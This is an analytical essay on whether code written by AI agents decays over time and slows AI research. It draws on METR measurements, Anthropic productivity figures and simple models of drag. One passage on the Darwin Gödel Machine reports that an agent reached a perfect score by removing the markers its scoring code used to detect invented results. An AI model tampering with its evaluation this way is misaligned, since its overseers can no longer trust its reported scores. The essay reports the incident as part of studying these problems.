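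At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, largely because Claude wrote much of it. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. It also asks whether another engineer can understand Claude's code and build on it, a test close to Eick and colleagues' definition of decay. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that they considered it roughly equal by June 2026. That is encouraging, but their opinion doesn't show how later changes to the code went.

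The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, and Anthropic gave it access to internal data and staff. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR examined the condition of the code.

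Agents are weaker at research without a checkable answer. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers and thousands of dollars in computing credit, and concluded that they could not yet do this kind of research.

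### Time horizons don't cover old code

The best-known measure of progress is METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Length means how long the task takes a human expert, not how long the model runs. METR fits a curve to each model's results on tasks of different lengths and finds where the success rate crosses 50%.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November update and reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the time horizon on the original plot doubled every four months, which is eightfold a year. This trend is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time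 horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

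A long time horizon doesn't show that a model can keep a codebase healthy. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks in the earlier suite as self-contained and well specified, unlike most real work, which draws on earlier conversations or familiarity with a codebase. It compares the horizon with what a new hire or freelancer could do. An agent in a fresh session is like a new hire in that it lacks this context, but these tasks don't ask it to take over a codebase that agents have patched over dozens of earlier sessions.

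An agent doing a very long task does have to build on code it wrote earlier in the same run. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. However, a well-specified task sets out its requirements at the start, whereas *SlopCodeBench* adds unexpected ones after the agent has finished. METR also found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

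The November update added more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America describes two, designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments, neither of which involves maintaining code. It also reports that OpenAI's models did worse on tasks from OpenAI employees than on METR's original suite. Similarly, Hong found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the research group Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. Old code might partly explain these gaps, but unclear instructions and the need for judgement could explain them just as well.

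The labs' internal figures include work on old code, because the agents work in the companies' real repositories. But running time and merged lines measure effort, so both would rise if decay doubled the number of edits a feature needed.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by fixing the goal. Participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further. Those who worked with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Claude Opus 4.6. This measures speed well, but it covers a single script that nobody had to extend afterwards.

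### How much research is eight times as much code?

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, estimated what Anthropic's eightfold increase in code means for research. A simple version uses a standard economic formula for work that needs two inputs, here code and everything else:

*U* = *M*^*β*

*M* is the increase in code, *β* is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, and *U* is the increase in what each researcher gets done. If *β* is one half, eight times as much code (*M* = 8) gives *U* = √8, or about 2.8 times as much research.

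Some of the extra code may be padding. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become 1.83 times as wordy, the trial's central estimate, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold and researchers get only about twice as much done. Kwa doubts that the padding is worse than that, but notes that code could become more bloated if researchers no longer have time to read it.

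Other code may be real but of little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page that shows the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete recalculation of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Kwa also tried a model that separates low-stakes from high-stakes code and assumes that AI speeds up high-stakes code much less. If researchers used to split their coding time evenly between the two, the eightfold total implies that they now write low-stakes code 23 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. Overall, Kwa guesses that coding agents make researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

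### Throwaway scripts and lasting code

Much low-stakes code is used too briefly for its design to decay. A researcher might ask an agent for a script that trains a small model with two learning rates and plots the results. The script has to be correct, but nobody needs it after the plot is made, so a 200-line function and three copies of the same loop don't matter.

Other research code lasts through many experiments, and decay could do more harm there. These examples are hypothetical:

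- A data pipeline turns raw text into training data. An agent that misses the existing filter for duplicate documents writes another, and the two disagree about what counts as a duplicate.
- A training framework runs the training of large models. Each new method adds a branch to the main loop, until nobody can tell which combinations of settings work.
- An evaluation suite measures what a trained model can do. A small change in how it handles errors can alter the score of every model it tests.
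- The agent's own harness also lasts, and its faults carry over into every other project.

High-stakes code probably lasts longer, though not always. If so, decay threatens the part of the work that AI has sped up least. Temporary code can also become permanent. A researcher who likes a script may copy it for the next experiment and later move it into the shared framework. Agents readily copy nearby code, so the script's shortcuts would then have many more chances to spread.

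### Evaluation code can be wrong without failing

People eventually notice decay in most software because a feature breaks or takes too long to build. A fault in an evaluation suite can go unnoticed because it may change a result only slightly.

Suppose an evaluation suite asks a model 500 questions, and a program extracts the final answer from each response. If the program can't read a response, it counts the answer as wrong. One day it crashes on an unusual response, and an agent fixes the crash by having the program skip any response it can't read. All the tests pass, because they contain only readable responses. The numbers here are invented:

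| Model | Right | Wrong | Unreadable | Score if unreadable counts as wrong | Score if the program skips them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 150 | 50 | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| B | 290 | 110 | 100 | 58.0% | 72.5% |

Model B is slightly worse than A, but it now looks almost six points better. If the lab adopts B's training method, later experiments start from the wrong model, and the team compares the results of those experiments with a score that measures something different from last month's.

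Patel and colleagues found that changes to error handling were the clearest sign that agent code would cause trouble later, so the example isn't far-fetched. But no published study has measured how often agents make such changes to evaluation code.

The harm depends on whether the error affects some models more than others. If A and B had the same number of unreadable responses, skipping them would raise both scores but leave the models in the right order. Automated research makes the harmful case more likely, because an agent that tries hundreds of training methods and keeps the highest scorer will tend to pick one that benefits from the error, which here would be a method that makes models give unreadable answers to hard questions.

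Fewer people may be in a position to notice such problems. The Next Web reports that channels where OpenAI's researchers asked each other for help have gone quiet, and that one team stopped holding office hours. A colleague asked for help might have remembered why unreadable answers counted as wrong. Agents have also been poor at judging what makes a good evaluation. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although METR now rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing them, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

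A team could guard against such errors by saving a few thousand old responses with their correct scores and rescoring them after every change to the suite. This takes little compute because no model has to run again. Any difference would block the change until somebody explained it. In the example, this check would have caught the new rule if the saved responses had included some unreadable ones. It wouldn't catch a mistake that already existed when the team saved the scores.

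### Systems that edit their own code

Research systems that run in a loop should be the best place to look for design decay over many rounds. The published results from the best-known ones include scores and papers, but apparently no measurements of how their code quality changed.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia described in 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own source code. The researchers test each new version on coding tasks and add it to an archive if it can still edit code. Later edits can start from any archived version. Over 80 rounds, the best version's score on a set of bug-fixing tasks rose from 20% to 50%. The agent improved far less when the researchers removed the archive and had it always continue from its latest version. They explain that a bad edit makes later improvements harder.

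This is a small piece of evidence that damage to an agent's own code can hold back its later work. It also shows that an agent can get around the problem by going back to an earlier version. But a "bad edit" here means one that lowered the score, so an edit that made the code messier without affecting the score would have stayed in the archive.

In the same project, an agent tampered with its evaluation. The researchers asked the system to stop inventing the results of tools it hadn't run. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring code used to detect invented results.

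Sakana AI's earlier system, the AI Scientist, generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. In its first version, each project started from a copy of code that people had written, so the system's changes didn't carry over to the next. Its experiments are throwaway scripts in the sense above, so we would learn little about decay even from many rounds of them.

In autoresearch, a project of about 630 lines that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, changes do carry over. An agent edits a training script, trains a small model for five minutes and keeps the edit if the model's score improves. The agent may not edit the file that prepares the data and calculates the score, which protects the evaluation from the kind of change described above. Under its instructions, simpler code is better and a tiny gain may not justify ugly code. The agent saves each successful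 edit as a commit, so somebody could measure complexity and duplication over hundreds of rounds with little effort.

*MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) presents a more demanding test from Epoch AI, in which a model rebuilds entire programs without seeing their source code. The model presumably has to extend its own code many times to finish. However, this tests whether a model can get a large program working, not whether it could keep changing the program afterwards.

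### A simple model of the drag

Without measurements, a model with invented numbers can at least show what the answer depends on. Suppose research proceeds in cycles, and design decay cuts the lab's speed by 3% each cycle. By cycle 20, the lab works at 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, of its original speed.

If better models also make each cycle 10% faster, the speed in cycle *n* becomes (1.10 × 0.97)ⁿ, which is about 3.7 times the original speed by cycle 20. Without the decay it would be 6.7 times the original speed, so the decay makes the lab 46% slower in cycle 20 than it would otherwise be.

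Suppose the lab spends 10% of its effort on upkeep and this removes the drag completely. Without gains from better models, it works at a constant 90% of its original speed. It becomes faster than a lab that does no upkeep in the fourth cycle, when the other lab's speed falls to 89%, and its total output is higher from the seventh. With the 10% gains from better models, its total output is higher from the sixth cycle, and after 20 cycles it has produced about a third more. Faster models therefore strengthen the case for upkeep here, because more of the total output comes from later cycles.

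These results assume that the drag stays at 3%. If decay compounds, the drag grows, and if better models cope with messy code more easily, it shrinks:

| Drag per cycle | Speed in cycle 20, no gain from better models | Speed in cycle 20, models add 10% per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 6.7 |
| 3% at first, then a tenth smaller each cycle | 0.77 | 5.2 |
| Constant 3% | 0.54 | 3.7 |
| 3% at first, then a tenth larger each cycle | 0.16 | 1.1 |

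In the last row, the lab speeds up until cycle 12 and then slows down, even though its models keep improving. In the second row, decay never reduces the lab's speed by more than about a quarter, however long it continues.

Nobody has measured the real drag per cycle for a lab. For comparison, He and colleagues estimate that added complexity cut the output of projects using Cursor by 22%, about the same loss as eight cycles of 3% drag. That estimate has the weaknesses discussed earlier and comes mostly from small open-source projects.

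### A brake or a running cost?

The argument that decay will slow AI research is stronger if we count changes instead of months. Eick and colleagues found slow decay over fifteen years of changes to telephone software. If changes grow in proportion to merged code, a lab that merges eight times as much code would make as many changes in less than two years. Better models, however, would still arrive at the same rate. Suppose each new model makes the lab 10% faster, and each cycle of changes still makes it 3% slower. The net effect of each new model is then a 3.5% gain in speed with two cycles per model, but a 2.6% loss with four. A lab that uses its agents to make more changes could therefore slow down, unless the extra changes include cleanup.

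The evidence from Anthropic supports the other side. METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration measures progress in capabilities, so it already includes any slowdown that decay had caused at the company by October 2026. Decay evidently didn't stop progress from speeding up, and it may not have mattered much. But most of the acceleration took place within a year, so the estimate can't rule out a slowdown from decay that takes longer to build up.

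Coding is also only part of research. In Kwa's simple formula, if coding falls to 54% of its speed and nothing else changes, each researcher gets √0.54, or 74%, as much done. AI progress also depends on computing power, and Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that raises the contribution of labour to the power of 0.55, which would reduce the overall slowdown to about 15%. The same reasoning shrinks the benefit of faster coding, so it doesn't affect whether the harm from decay outweighs the gains from better models. It does mean that even serious decay would slow AI progress much less than it slows programming.

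Labs may also replace their code before it gets old. If a new training method makes half of a framework obsolete, an agent can write a new one. The argument that agents can rewrite code cheaply is stronger at a company with huge computing budgets and its own unreleased models. Anthropic has sped up even though Claude Code contains an enormous `print.ts` function.

This argument applies less well to wrong results, because a faster lab runs more experiments that build on them. Better models could still help if someone tells them to look for errors, since Sun and colleagues' models usually found their own security bugs when asked. A lab could have agents regularly audit its evaluation suite, but an agent can only tell a mistake from a deliberate choice if someone has written down how the scoring should work.
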